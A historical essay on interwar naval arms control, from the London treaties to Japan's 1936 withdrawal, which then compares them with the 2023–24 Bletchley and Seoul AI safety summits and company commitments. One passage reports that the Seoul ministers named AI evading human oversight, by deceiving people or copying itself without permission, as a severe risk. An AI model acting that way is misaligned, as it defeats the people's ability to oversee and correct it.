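The scandal over William Shearer may have helped the 1930 conference succeed. Three American shipbuilding companies had hired him as a lobbyist in March 1927, and he spent the Geneva conference posing as a journalist and feeding anti-British material to reporters. In 1929 he sued the companies for fees he said they owed him, and the Senate investigated. Fanning doubts that he made much difference at Geneva, where the governments could have disagreed without him. But Hall believes that the scandal improved American opinion before the London conference. It probably embarrassed the opponents of limits,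 who had to show that they were not speaking for the shipyards.

### The talks of 1929

Herbert Hoover became president in March 1929, and in June Ramsay MacDonald formed a Labour government in Britain. Both wanted a naval agreement more than their predecessors had. MacDonald and Charles Dawes, the new American ambassador, began talks within days of Dawes's arrival. On 24 July MacDonald suspended work on two cruisers, and Hoover responded by delaying three American ones.

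MacDonald accepted parity with the United States, and the Admiralty came down from 70 cruisers to 50. *The Geneva Naval Conference, 1927*, a U.S. State Department history, gives the understanding as 50 cruisers and 339,000 tons, with the number of heavy ships still undecided. Britain had 63 cruisers built or building in 1926, so the new figure meant shrinking the fleet instead of expanding it. The Admiralty agreed to 50 only until 1936. It was unlikely to get 70 anyway, since some ministers had pointed out during the Geneva conference that the cabinet had never committed to building that many.

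The two governments also had a new idea for comparing unlike ships, a formula that Gibson had proposed in April 1929 and newspapers called the "yardstick". It would take account of a cruiser's age and guns as well as its tonnage. If a ton of light cruiser is worth less in a fight than a ton of heavy cruiser, a navy that prefers light ships should be allowed more tons.

The fleets in the 400,000-ton example show how this might work. Suppose the two sides agree to count a ton of light cruiser as three-quarters of a ton. The American fleet of 25 heavy and 20 light ships then counts as 362,500 tons, and the British fleet of 15 heavy and 41 light ships counts as 334,500. To make up the difference, Britain may build six more light cruisers, giving it 62 cruisers in all. If a light ton counts as only half, Britain may build seventeen more, giving it 73, which is more than it asked for at Geneva.

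The choice of weight in the yardstick decided how many ships each side could have, so the admirals could have fought over the weight as they had fought over the ships. Hoover and MacDonald never published an agreed formula, but the yardstick still helped by letting both leaders tell their voters that they had won parity, even though the two fleets looked different. MacDonald no longer had to match American tonnage exactly, and Hoover could accept a smaller total without admitting inferiority.

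MacDonald visited Hoover in October 1929. By then they disagreed about little more than three heavy cruisers. The Americans wanted 21, and the British wanted them to stop at 18. Britain sent invitations to a five-power conference that month.

### The bargain in London

The London delegations were much more senior than those of 1927. MacDonald led the British, Secretary of State Henry Stimson the Americans, and Wakatsuki Reijirō, a former prime minister, the Japanese. The American naval advisers had changed too. Jones, who still wanted 21 heavy cruisers, served only briefly, according to Fanning, and the delegation relied on Admiral William Pratt, who favoured cruisers with 6-inch guns. Hoover's delegation could therefore settle on 18 heavy cruisers with a senior admiral's support.

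Japan was harder to satisfy, because its navy wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers and in smaller warships overall, and to keep its large submarine force. Senator David Reed, an American delegate, worked out a compromise in March with Matsudaira Tsuneo, Japan's ambassador in London. Japan would accept 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, and the United States would start its last three heavy cruisers one at a time, in 1933, 1934 and 1935. Only the first could be ready before 1937.

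Under the 1930 treaty, Wakatsuki could say that Japan had about 70 per cent of American heavy cruiser tonnage for as long as the treaty lasted, while Stimson could say that he had conceded 60. Japan's twelve heavy cruisers weighed 108,400 tons, which was 60 per cent of the full American allowance of 180,000. But the United States would have only fifteen heavy cruisers, or 150,000 tons, in 1935, and sixteen at the end of 1936. That put Japan at 72 per cent in 1935, when a new conference was due, and at 68 per cent at the end of 1936, when the treaty expired.

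The limits in the treaty of 22 April 1930 were these:

| Type of ship (tons) | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 (18 ships) | 146,800 (15 ships) | 108,400 (12 ships) |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 |

Japan's overall total was just under 70 per cent of the American total. Britain's two cruiser figures add up to 339,000 tons, the same amount as in the 1929 talks. The American figures add up to 323,500 tons, which looks like less than parity with Britain.

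The treaty dealt with this by letting the United States give up any of its last three heavy cruisers and build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each. If it gave up all three, it would have 15 heavy cruisers, as Britain did, and a total of 338,998 tons of cruisers, two tons less than Britain. In effect, the delegates had settled on a yardstick after all. They counted a ton of light cruiser as about two-thirds of a ton of heavy cruiser, choosing the rate that made the two fleets equal.

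The three powers also put off building replacement battleships until after 1936 and took nine old ones out of their battle fleets: five British, three American and one Japanese. That left Britain and the United States with fifteen each and Japan with nine.

Jon Hoffman, a historian and U.S. Marine Corps officer, notes that the treaty mostly capped the fleets at their existing size. Still, Japan's naval building fell in 1930 and 1931 to its lowest level since the war, which he attributes to a government determined both to keep to the treaty and to save money.

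### The cost of agreement

France and Italy attended in 1930 but stayed out of the limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Italy demanded parity with France at whatever level France chose. France refused because it had both Atlantic and Mediterranean coasts and an empire to protect. It would consider lower numbers only in return for a promise of help if someone attacked it, which neither Britain nor the United States would give. France and Italy did sign the less contentious parts of the treaty, including the delay in building battleships.

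This left Britain exposed, since it had promised to hold its fleet to a fixed size while two European neighbours could build freely. The treaty therefore included an escalator clause, which let any of the three powers exceed its limits if it believed another country's new ships threatened its security. Hall concludes that the whole system was vulnerable because it did not cover every country or every type of weapon.

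In Japan the treaty set off a political crisis. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted the compromise over the objections of the Naval General Staff, whose chief, Katō Kanji, had opposed the 60 per cent ratio in 1921. Katō's supporters argued that the cabinet had usurped the emperor's constitutional power of supreme command over the armed forces by fixing the size of the fleet against the staff's advice. Katō resigned in June, and Hamaguchi forced the treaty through the last stage of ratification in October. In November a nationalist shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo Station, and he died of the wound the following year.

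Stimson and Wakatsuki had designed the compromise so that each could describe it favourably at home. This worked well enough in Washington, but the naval staff in Tokyo calculated that Japan would fall to 60 per cent once the last American cruisers were finished. The Japanese government understood its rivals' plans better in 1930 than ever before, and its opponents at home based their best argument on that knowledge.

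### Preparation or lower demands?

One explanation is that the governments prepared properly for London and kept their admirals under control. *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference* reports that the governments drew this lesson from Geneva and decided that technical specialists should only advise. Hall also considers the lack of diplomatic groundwork one of the main causes of failure. Fanning stresses political will, noting that President Harding had badly wanted a treaty in 1921, whereas in 1927 Coolidge and the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, took little interest and both went away during the conference.

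The rival explanation is that by 1930 the governments wanted less cruiser tonnage. In 1927 Britain would not accept fewer than 70 cruisers, and the lowest tonnage Kellogg had heard for them was 462,000. The Americans would not go above 400,000, so even skilful negotiators could not have found a total that satisfied both. By 1930 Britain had come down to 339,000 tons, which was below the 1927 American limit.

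Unfortunately for anyone trying to choose between them, almost everything changed in the same direction.

| | Geneva, 1927 | London, 1930 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier talks | Almost none | Several months, led by the heads of government |
| British government | Conservative | Labour |
| British demand | 70 cruisers | 50 cruisers |
| Heavy cruisers approved by Congress | 8 | 23 |
| American economy | Booming | Entering the Depression |

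The Depression cannot explain the British concession on which the agreement rested, because MacDonald had already accepted 50 cruisers when the New York stock market crashed at the end of October 1929. It may have made it easier to postpone battleship construction and to get the treaty ratified.

The admirals' influence explains less of the failure at Geneva than it seems to, because civilian control would have helped only if the civilians had wanted a deal. The British admirals at Geneva accepted the compromise of 17 July, but the cabinet in London overruled them. Admiral Beatty led the opposition, but Churchill, a civilian, had already said he was "not over-anxious" about a breakdown. Coolidge, another civilian, told Kellogg not to deviate from the American plan. Kellogg was more flexible than his naval advisers but deferred to them on technical questions.

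Preparation alone was not enough, either. Britain and France prepared their 1928 agreement quietly and in detail, but without the United States, whose consent they needed, and it damaged relations with the Americans more than anything said at Geneva. If Britain and the United States had talked in early 1927, they would presumably have discovered that Britain wanted 70 cruisers and that the Americans would not accept that many. They might then have cancelled the conference and avoided a public quarrel, but they would not have had a treaty.

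Lower British demands were therefore necessary, and they probably came mainly from the change of government in London. It is harder to tell whether they would have been enough without preparation. Even in 1929, Hoover and MacDonald needed months to deal with the heavy cruisers, and without those talks the delegates in London could have failed over that issue alone. The question cannot be settled because there was never a well-prepared conference at which Britain still demanded 70 cruisers, or a badly prepared one at which it asked for 50.

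### Power or learning?

Realists, who are sceptical of international institutions, can explain both meetings without giving either much credit. On this reading, the conferences made Britain's unavoidable loss of naval supremacy less painful. The United States was richer than Britain and could outbuild it whenever Congress chose to. According to Hall, the naval treaties let Britain give up its supremacy gracefully by calling the result "parity". American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament Between the world wars 1919 1939* attributes the Washington treaty to political calm and thrift, and the same reasoning fits London.

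American bargaining power had also grown. Kellogg noted that the United States had nothing to offer at Geneva, whereas at Washington it had offered to scrap half-built battleships. By 1930 it had fifteen more cruisers to bargain with. According to Academic.ru's *Geneva Naval Conference*, supporters of a big navy had argued after Geneva that only a new building programme would force rivals to agree. They may have been right, but the Conservatives did not give way when the building bill passed in February 1929. Britain changed its position only after Labour took office, so the programme cannot have had the same effect on both governments.

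Institutionalists such as Keohane take the more hopeful view, and their best evidence is in the technical provisions of the London treaty. On 8 July 1927, while the cruiser talks were going badly, the technical committee at Geneva agreed to limit the largest destroyers to 1,850 tons and ordinary ones to 1,500. The larger kind could make up 16 per cent of a navy's destroyer tonnage. The committee also exempted most ships under 600 tons. All four numbers reappear in the London treaty. The Geneva conference ended without an agreement, but the delegates of 1930 did not have to negotiate destroyer limits from the beginning.

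Both governments also learned at Geneva what they disagreed about. Before the conference, the Americans thought that Britain had accepted parity in all ships. Afterwards they knew about the 70 cruisers, and the British knew that Washington would not accept a ban on new 8-inch guns. Bridgeman and Kellogg both said later that the delegates had found a good deal of common ground. But the conference led to eighteen months of hostility, and the governments might have learned the same thing with less of it through talks between ambassadors.

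The balance of power can explain why Britain would sooner or later have to accept American equality, but not why it did so in 1929. The reasons for the timing were a general election, a new prime minister and a better understanding of what the Americans would accept. Realists could reply, and would be partly right, that destroyer sizes were easy to agree on because nobody cared much about them. But the power of the two countries did not change greatly between 1927 and 1930, and the first conference failed while the second succeeded.

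### Meeting when agreement is already near

Hoover and MacDonald had settled most of the Anglo-American dispute before Britain sent out invitations to the London conference, so their talks deserve most of the credit for settling it. A conference called at that stage was already likely to succeed.

Geneva was less affected by this problem, because Coolidge called it before anyone knew whether a deal was possible. It is a discouraging test of what a meeting can do by itself, since it produced some useful technical rules but made both sides more stubborn on the main dispute. The London conference itself contributed more to the agreement with Japan than to the one with Britain. Hoover and MacDonald had left the Japanese ratio open, and Reed and Matsudaira reached their compromise in the eighth week.

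A planned meeting can also affect governments before it begins. The Washington powers expected to hold a review conference in 1931, before the pause in battleship building ran out. This gave Hoover and MacDonald a reason to settle the cruiser dispute in 1929. Otherwise the 1931 conference might fail as Geneva had, with battleships at stake as well. Nobody can say how much this date influenced them compared with the election, the cost of the ships and the memory of 1927.

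## Why did Japan leave the 1935–36 conference?

The Japanese delegation withdrew from the second London conference on 15 January 1936, five weeks after it opened. The 1930 treaty required a conference in 1935. By the time the powers met, Japan had spent more than a year demanding a fleet equal to the American and British ones and had given notice that it would end the Washington treaty.

### Danger and humiliation

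Japanese admirals thought the ratio dangerous because it still allowed the United States to build many more ships. At the end of 1933 Japan was only 600 tons below its limits under the 1930 treaty, while the United States was 157,280 tons below its own, according to Hall. If both figures refer to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, Japan had about 366,000 tons of these ships and the United States about 369,000. Japan had almost caught up because it had built nearly its full allowance and the United States had not.

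In March 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt signed a law authorising 102 ships and 1,184 naval aircraft, enough to bring the American navy up to its treaty limits by 1942. Congress had yet to fund the programme, but if it did, Japan would fall from 99 per cent of American tonnage in these types of ship to 70 per cent. The treaty would allow this expansion but forbid Japan to respond.

The American navy secretary, Claude Swanson, said his fleet should be strong enough to protect every American overseas possession. The Japanese concluded that a fleet able to defend the Philippines could also attack Japan. A Japanese fleet that could keep the Americans away from Japan could probably also take the Philippines, so it is hard to see what ratio could have made both countries feel safe.

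Many officers also saw the ratio as an insult. Admiral Katō Kanji, who had opposed it since 1921, wrote in the Japanese press that equal armament was "the prerogative of every independent nation". This made a compromise much harder, because diplomats can bargain over numbers more easily than over a right. As late as December 1932, Japan had proposed new ratios of 11:8 in battleships and 12:10 in heavy cruisers.

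The two complaints were not always consistent. Grew (1934), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, pointed out that Japan's navy and press insisted that anything less than parity left the country defenceless. The press and public also boasted that the Japanese navy could easily beat the American one.

After the political crisis over the 1930 treaty, Katō's supporters took control of the navy. They forced the senior officers who had backed the treaty into early retirement. New regulations gave the naval chief of staff full responsibility for the size of the fleet, so the cabinet could no longer overrule him. In June 1934 every officer of captain's rank or above signed a petition to end the Washington treaty. Captain Shimomura Shōsuke, whom the naval staff sent abroad that summer to discuss the coming conference, told an American attaché that no delegate who accepted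 the existing ratio could return to Japan to live.

### The talks of 1934

Britain prepared for the conference with separate talks, as it had in 1929, but this time they went badly even with the Americans. In June 1934 Norman Davis, the chief American delegate, proposed to keep the ratios and cut every fleet by 20 per cent. The British again asked for 70 cruisers. They now wanted to be able to face Japan and the strongest European navy at the same time. The Americans had not expected this, as they had been thinking almost entirely about Japan.

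The Japanese government settled its policy before its delegates arrived in October. On 7 September the American naval attaché reported that Japan had decided to terminate the Washington treaty by the end of the year and to claim equality. He thought Japan would still sign a new treaty if the others recognised its "just claims".

In London the Japanese delegates proposed to achieve equality through a "common upper limit", a single maximum tonnage for all navies. Every country could build up to it, although the Japanese argued that the smaller powers would build only what they needed. Japan also wanted to abolish battleships, aircraft carriers and heavy cruisers as "offensive" weapons. It counted submarines as defensive and, if battleships remained, wanted up to 120,000 tons of them, more than twice its limit under the 1930 treaty.

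The British suggested that the powers recognise one another's equal status and that each then "voluntarily" announce a building programme. Japan's programme would stay close to the old ratio, so Japan would have the right to equality but not use it. Japan's ambassador, Matsudaira Tsuneo, replied on 19 November that his government could not accept "nominal equality combined with a binding obligation to preserve existing ratios".

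Neville Chamberlain, who ran the British Treasury, then pushed for a larger concession. Under his "sloping line", Japan could close the gap with Britain slowly at first and faster after 1942, by which time Britain hoped to have dealt with the German threat. The British kept this plan from the Americans, who would have rejected it. Japan's delegates discussed the details, but they had no instructions from Tokyo and did not commit their government.

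Hall calls the British search for a middle course "the pursuit of a mirage", and he seems to be right. The sloping line offered Japan an actual increase, which no earlier proposal had done, but Japan still didn't change its position.

The talks closed on 19 December, and on 29 December Japan gave formal notice that it was ending the Washington treaty. The treaty would therefore end on 31 December 1936, the earliest date it allowed. If Japan had waited until January, the treaty would have continued into 1937.

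### Why Washington and London refused equality

Davis (1936) told a Senate committee in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* that the Japanese plan would change the 5-5-3 ratio to either 3-3-3 or 5-5-5. Based on the Washington totals for capital ships, 3-3-3 would require the United States and Britain to scrap 210,000 tons each. 5-5-5 would let Japan add 210,000 tons, or six of the largest battleships the treaty permitted.

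The Americans objected that equal fleets do not make countries equally safe. In *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, Davis argued that safety also depends on a country's distance from rivals, its coastline, its bases and how much territory it has to protect. "It is possible to change some factors; it is not possible to change geography," he told the conference. Japan could keep its whole fleet near home, while the United States had two ocean coasts and possessions on the far side of the Pacific.

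Britain's position was worse. If Britain and Japan each had fifteen battleships and Britain kept six at home to watch Germany and Italy, it could send nine to the Far East. They would face fifteen Japanese battleships, instead of the nine Japan would have had under the old ratio.

Davis also claimed that the existing treaties gave everyone equal security. This is more doubtful, because the Americans were judging Japan's security for it and concluded that the existing arrangement was right. Japan's proposal included a small adjustment for countries with greater needs, but Davis considered it far too small.

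The American government was also willing to refuse Japan's demand for parity, because it believed it could outbuild Japan without a treaty. It would rather let the treaty system collapse, with Japan taking the blame, than weaken the ratio. Britain could less easily afford an arms race, so it kept looking for a compromise after the Americans had stopped.

### Britain's agreement with Germany

Between Japan's notice and the conference, Britain made a naval agreement with Germany that alarmed France. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German fleet to 108,000 tons. By early 1935 Germany was openly rearming, and Hitler had twice told British visitors that he wanted a fleet 35 per cent the size of Britain's. The British had hoped he would settle for 178,000 tons until 1942. On 18 June 1935 they accepted 35 per cent, with a higher share for submarines.

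This seemed a good arrangement to the British government. Hitler had already discarded the Versailles limits on his army and air force, so a naval limit he had proposed himself seemed better than none. It would also leave Britain enough ships to send some to the Far East.

The French had to consider Germany and Italy together. By Hall's figures, the French fleet was about 700,000 tons in 1934, and the Italian fleet was about 175,000 tons smaller.

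| German fleet (tons) | Germany and Italy together | France |
|---|---|---|
| 108,000, the Versailles limit | 633,000 | 700,000 |
| 178,000, the British hope | 703,000 | 700,000 |
| About 400,000, or 35 per cent of Britain's fleet | 925,000 | 700,000 |

Germany could not build such a fleet quickly, and British officials doubted that it could do so before 1942. But the way Britain made the agreement hurt French trust as much as the size of the fleet it allowed. In February, Britain and France had jointly invited Germany to negotiate a replacement for the Versailles limits. In April, at Stresa in Italy, they had joined Italy in condemning Germany for breaking treaties unilaterally. Two months later, Britain gave up one of the Versailles limits without French consent.

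France still came to London and signed a treaty with Britain the following March, but it would not accept a ceiling on its total tonnage. The prospect of a German fleet almost four times the old limit gave it a good reason to refuse. The Anglo-German agreement was probably not the only cause, since France had already refused a ceiling on its smaller warships in 1930.

### Five weeks in London

The conference opened on 9 December 1935, and Admiral Nagano Osami again presented the common upper limit. The naval correspondent of *The Times* reported that by mid-January Nagano's instructions were "no rupture but no concession" (*Admiral Nagano's Difficulty*, Papers Past). He could hardly follow both instructions, because the other delegations wanted to settle the question and move on to other matters.

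On 15 January 1936, the other delegations rejected Japan's plan for a common naval limit one after another. Canada, South Africa and India opposed it, according to Papers Past. The Irish delegate gave no opinion on its merits but observed that if every power could build up to the common limit, so could the Irish Free State, which had no navy. The Japanese then announced that they were leaving, and their spokesman blamed the "adamant opposition" of the others.

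The Ashburton Guardian's *Japan Remaining* (1936) carried a report from the Tokyo newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* that Japan's foreign ministry wanted more time to persuade the other delegations to accept the common upper limit, while naval spokesmen wanted an early break. This is some evidence that the outcome was still open in January, but nothing in the report suggests that the ministry would have given up the demand.

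The evidence that Tokyo had already decided is much stronger. A senior admiral told the American attaché in 1933 that Japan would demand parity in 1935, adding, "If our demand is rejected, we shall return home". The government adopted that demand in September 1934, gave notice in December and rejected every compromise that Britain offered. The conference provided the date and public setting for Japan's departure but did not cause it.

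The earlier conferences may have contributed more to Japan's departure. Japanese naval officers resented the 1930 treaty, and the fixed date for the next meeting gave them something to organise around. Without that date, they might have complained about the ratio for years and never forced a decision. But the American building programme would have forced one sooner or later.

### What the others signed

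The remaining delegations carried on, and on 25 March 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty, to run until the end of 1942. Italy, then under League of Nations sanctions for invading Abyssinia, did not sign. The treaty limited only the size of each new ship and its guns, with no ratios or limits on the number of ships, according to the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*.

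| Type of ship | Largest size (tons) | Largest gun (inches) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ship | 35,000 | 14, or 16 if Japan or Italy did not agree |
| Aircraft carrier | 23,000 | 6.1 |
| Cruiser | 8,000 | 6.1 |
| Submarine | 2,000 | 5.1 |

The cruiser limits gave Britain the pause in building heavy cruisers that it had sought since 1927, at least until 1943.

The most original part of the treaty required the parties to exchange information. Each had to send the others its building programme in the first four months of every year. At least four months before laying a keel, it also had to report the ship's dimensions, speed, engines, guns, torpedo tubes and aircraft. If it changed the design significantly before starting work, the four months began again. A government could build as many battleships as it liked, but it could no longer surprise the others with a new one unless it broke the treaty.

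The treaty also had several escalator clauses. If an outside country built a battleship, carrier or submarine above the limits, any party could announce that it would exceed them too. It then had to explain its plans and consult the others for three months to try to keep the increase as small as possible. A party could change its annual programme for other security reasons, but it could not cite another party's lawful building as the reason.

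Davis told the senators that the earlier treaties had failed because they were too rigid, and that a looser one might last longer. He was partly making the best of a poor result, since he admitted the Americans had wanted limits on total tonnage.

### The treaty by 1938

Britain and the United States had designed new battleships for a 14-inch gun limit, but Japan refused to accept it, so the maximum from April 1937 was 16 inches. The British kept 14-inch guns on their *King George V* battleships because redesigning the ships would have delayed them by eighteen months. The Americans switched to 16-inch guns on their two *North Carolina* ships, but this left the ships with armour too thin to resist shells as heavy as their own.

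The Office of the Historian's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, Japan, 1931–1941* shows that Japan also rejected a proposal from the three signatories to exchange information on shipbuilding. In November 1937 Japan had secretly begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. Without reliable information about Japanese ships, the three governments used the escalator clause in 1938 to raise their own limit to 45,000 tons.

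The clause worked in a narrow sense, because the three governments consulted one another and agreed on a new figure, which still gave each some idea of what the other two would build. But the clause did not restrain Japan, and in September 1939 the war in Europe ended the arrangement in practice.

### What the others learned

The American and British governments learned from the talks that Japan would not accept a smaller fleet by treaty. Few people seem to have been surprised when Japan left. The U.S. Naval Institute says Tokyo had been sending signals for months, and the *Washington Post* found "no cause for excitement" in the news. Hector Bywater, a British naval journalist, wrote in *The Withdrawal* (Papers Past) that the Americans would now certainly complete their programme and have the world's greatest navy by 1942.

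They were less successful at predicting what Japan would do next. Two days before the notice, Grew, who knew the country well, wrote that Japan would never invite a building race, partly because it could not afford one. He expected it to seek a compromise once the Americans had built up to their limits. In January 1936 Japan's spokesman likewise said, according to Papers Past, that Japan did not mean to build up to the British and American level, although Japanese designers were already working on the battleship *Yamato*.

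The talks therefore revealed Japan's demands much better than its plans. Britain and the United States learned to work together more closely, which Grew considered the most valuable result of the 1934 talks, although the British had spent much of them negotiating with Japan without the Americans' knowledge.

### Why an expected exit can end restraint early

A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why governments worry about a rival that may leave. In this example, which uses numbers chosen only for illustration, two navies each decide every round whether to respect a limit or break it. If both respect it, each gets 3 points, and if both break it, each gets 1. If only one breaks it, that navy gets 5 and the other gets 0. Once either navy breaks the limit, both break it in every later round.

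Let *w* be the weight that a navy puts on the next round compared with the present one. It can then compare two totals:

- Restraint in every round is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, which equals 3/(1 − *w*).
- Cheating now is worth 5 + *w* + *w*² + …, which equals 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Restraint is worth at least as much as the other choice when *w* is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5 or higher. At exactly 0.5, both are worth 6.

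The weight a government gives the next round depends on how much it cares about the future and how likely it thinks the arrangement is to continue. If it values the next round at 0.9 of this one, restraint makes sense only if 0.9 times the chance of continuing is at least 0.5, which requires a chance of at least 56 per cent.

| Chance that the arrangement continues | Weight on the next round | Value of restraint | Value of cheating |
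|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.72 | 10.7 | 7.6 |
| 56% | 0.50 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 30% | 0.27 | 4.1 | 5.4 |

A government that hears its rival is likely to leave might move from the top row to the bottom one, where it should cheat at once, even though the rival is still keeping to the limit. The problem is worse if both sides know exactly when the arrangement will end. Neither has a reason to hold back in the last round, so neither can gain by holding back in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

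This did not quite happen after December 1934. The Americans knew that the Washington treaty would end in two years, but their building programme stayed within its limits. A battleship begun illegally in 1935 would hardly have been ready before the treaty expired, and the Americans would have taken the blame they wanted Japan to bear. Restraint ended early mainly in design work, which rivals could not see.

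The game also gives both navies the same payoff for restraint, though they plainly valued it differently. If Japanese officers disliked the ratio so much that restraint was worth only 1.5 points to them, the necessary weight rises to (5 − 1.5)/(5 − 1), or 0.875, and the arrangement must have a 97 per cent chance of continuing. On those figures, Japan would have wanted to leave even if it was almost completely confident in the Americans.

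The model leaves out other things that mattered in 1935. It has only two players, while Britain had to watch Germany and Italy as well as Japan. It treats each country as a single decision-maker, so it cannot represent a navy that overrules its own foreign ministry. It also treats leaving as a form of cheating, whereas Japan gave proper notice.

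## What did the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits settle?

Governments and companies agreed on five texts at Bletchley Park and Seoul between November 2023 and May 2024, none of them a treaty. Japan's delegates left the London naval conference in 1936 over the ratio between national fleet sizes. Nobody proposed any ratio at the AI summits, so no delegation had a comparable reason to leave.

| Text | Date | Who agreed | Main promise | China |
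|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Study the risks together and meet again | Agreed |
| Statement on safety testing | 2 November 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and leading AI companies | Test models before and after release | Not a party |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Support AI institutes and link them | Not a party |
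| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies | Set risk thresholds and respect them | One Chinese company |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Identify thresholds for severe risk | Attended but did not sign |

### What 28 countries agreed at Bletchley Park

Britain brought together governments from every inhabited continent, including Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia as well as the rich countries with large AI companies. Russia was not among them. China's presence mattered most, because an agreement without it would have left out the main foreign competitors of the American laboratories, much as the 1930 cruiser limits left out France and Italy. In *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, a press release from the Seoul summit, the UK government called the United States and China the world's two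 biggest AI powers.

In the text published by the UK, the 28 governments jointly expressed concern that people would misuse frontier AI, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, or that the models would not do what their makers intended. They also accepted that this could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

The United States and China signed the same description of the danger for the first time, and the UK government called the declaration a "world-first agreement". But the declaration did not establish what the signatories could expect from one another. After Bletchley, American officials knew that the Chinese government considered frontier AI risky, and that it knew the US government agreed. The declaration contained no information about what Chinese laboratories would train next or what the Chinese government would let them release.

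The signatories promised to build a common scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own policies, support an international research network and meet again in 2024, without setting dates for the first three. They set no limit on any system and required no tests. They did not agree to tell each other about models their companies were planning or say what level of risk would be too high. The words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" occur five times, and each government kept the right to choose an approach that suited its national circumstances. The signatories assigned companies a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety but only encouraged them to be open about their plans.

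### The smaller group that agreed on testing

On the second day, a smaller group made a more practical agreement, which appears in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The group consisted of Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union. Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI also took part.

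The governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders test frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. They wanted tests for dangers to national security and public safety, among other things. They also planned to share the results, where it was safe, with other countries where a company would release the model. The UK government (2023) presented this as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for deciding whether their models were safe.

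Neither the Chinese government nor any Chinese company was part of this agreement. The participants spoke of working with governments that had "aligned interests", so the omission was probably deliberate. Testing a model before release gives outsiders access to an unfinished product, and neither Washington nor Beijing would readily give the other's experts that access. China therefore joined the agreement that required the least of it, but not this one, which might have revealed something about each country's models.

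Four large developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the British institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The institute was less than six months old, which may explain some of the delay, but companies also faced no penalty for failing to keep the promise.

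### Two government texts at Seoul

The same ten countries and the European Union that had agreed on testing at Bletchley issued the Seoul Declaration at an online leaders' meeting on 21 May 2024. According to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals, which left room for later hosts to change the agenda. They also attached a statement of intent to build a network of AI institutes.

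Ministers from a larger group of countries signed a separate statement the next day. Twenty-five countries supported both this statement and the Bletchley Declaration: Australia, Britain, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Brazil, China and Ireland had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign the Seoul statement. Mexico and New Zealand, which had not been at Bletchley, signed at Seoul.

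China took part in the Seoul summit but did not sign the text. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that Chinese officials, academics and companies attended in person and that China joined the ministers' discussion of safety. British officials gave no reason why China did not sign. Beijing may have objected to the text, which was more specific than the Bletchley Declaration, but countries can have other reasons for not signing. Ireland did not sign either, although the European Union, to which it belongs, did.

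The ministers named AI abilities that worried them, including giving meaningful help to terrorists or other non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe if nothing were done to reduce them, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit.

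British officials described this more boldly as an agreement to develop shared thresholds. Common numerical thresholds would have been closer to the 35,000-ton limit on battleships. It is unclear whether governments ever drafted the proposals.

### The companies' promise

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China.

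Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. According to the archived text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company would proceed as follows:

1. It decides which severe risks would be intolerable and sets a threshold for each.
2. It tests its models to see how close they come to the thresholds.
3. It adds safeguards and judges how much risk remains.
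4. It continues only if the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The fourth step was much firmer than anything the governments had promised. But each company set its own thresholds, with advice from its government "as appropriate", and judged whether it had crossed them. Tech Monitor reported that the companies had no common, precise definition.

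Suppose one company's threshold is a model that can help a beginner make a dangerous virus, while another's is a model that can help a trained biologist make one faster. Each builds a model that would help the biologist but not the beginner, and neither can find a safeguard that works. Each company will have kept its commitments if the second stops and the first releases its model. Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI safety researcher, welcomed the commitments but pointed out that the thresholds needed to be compatible across companies.

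The companies also kept the right to change their methods as the science developed, provided they explained the changes publicly. This was reasonable in such a fast-moving field, but the right also covers the paragraph containing the promise to stop. A company could therefore weaken that promise, publish its reasons and argue that it had followed the agreement.

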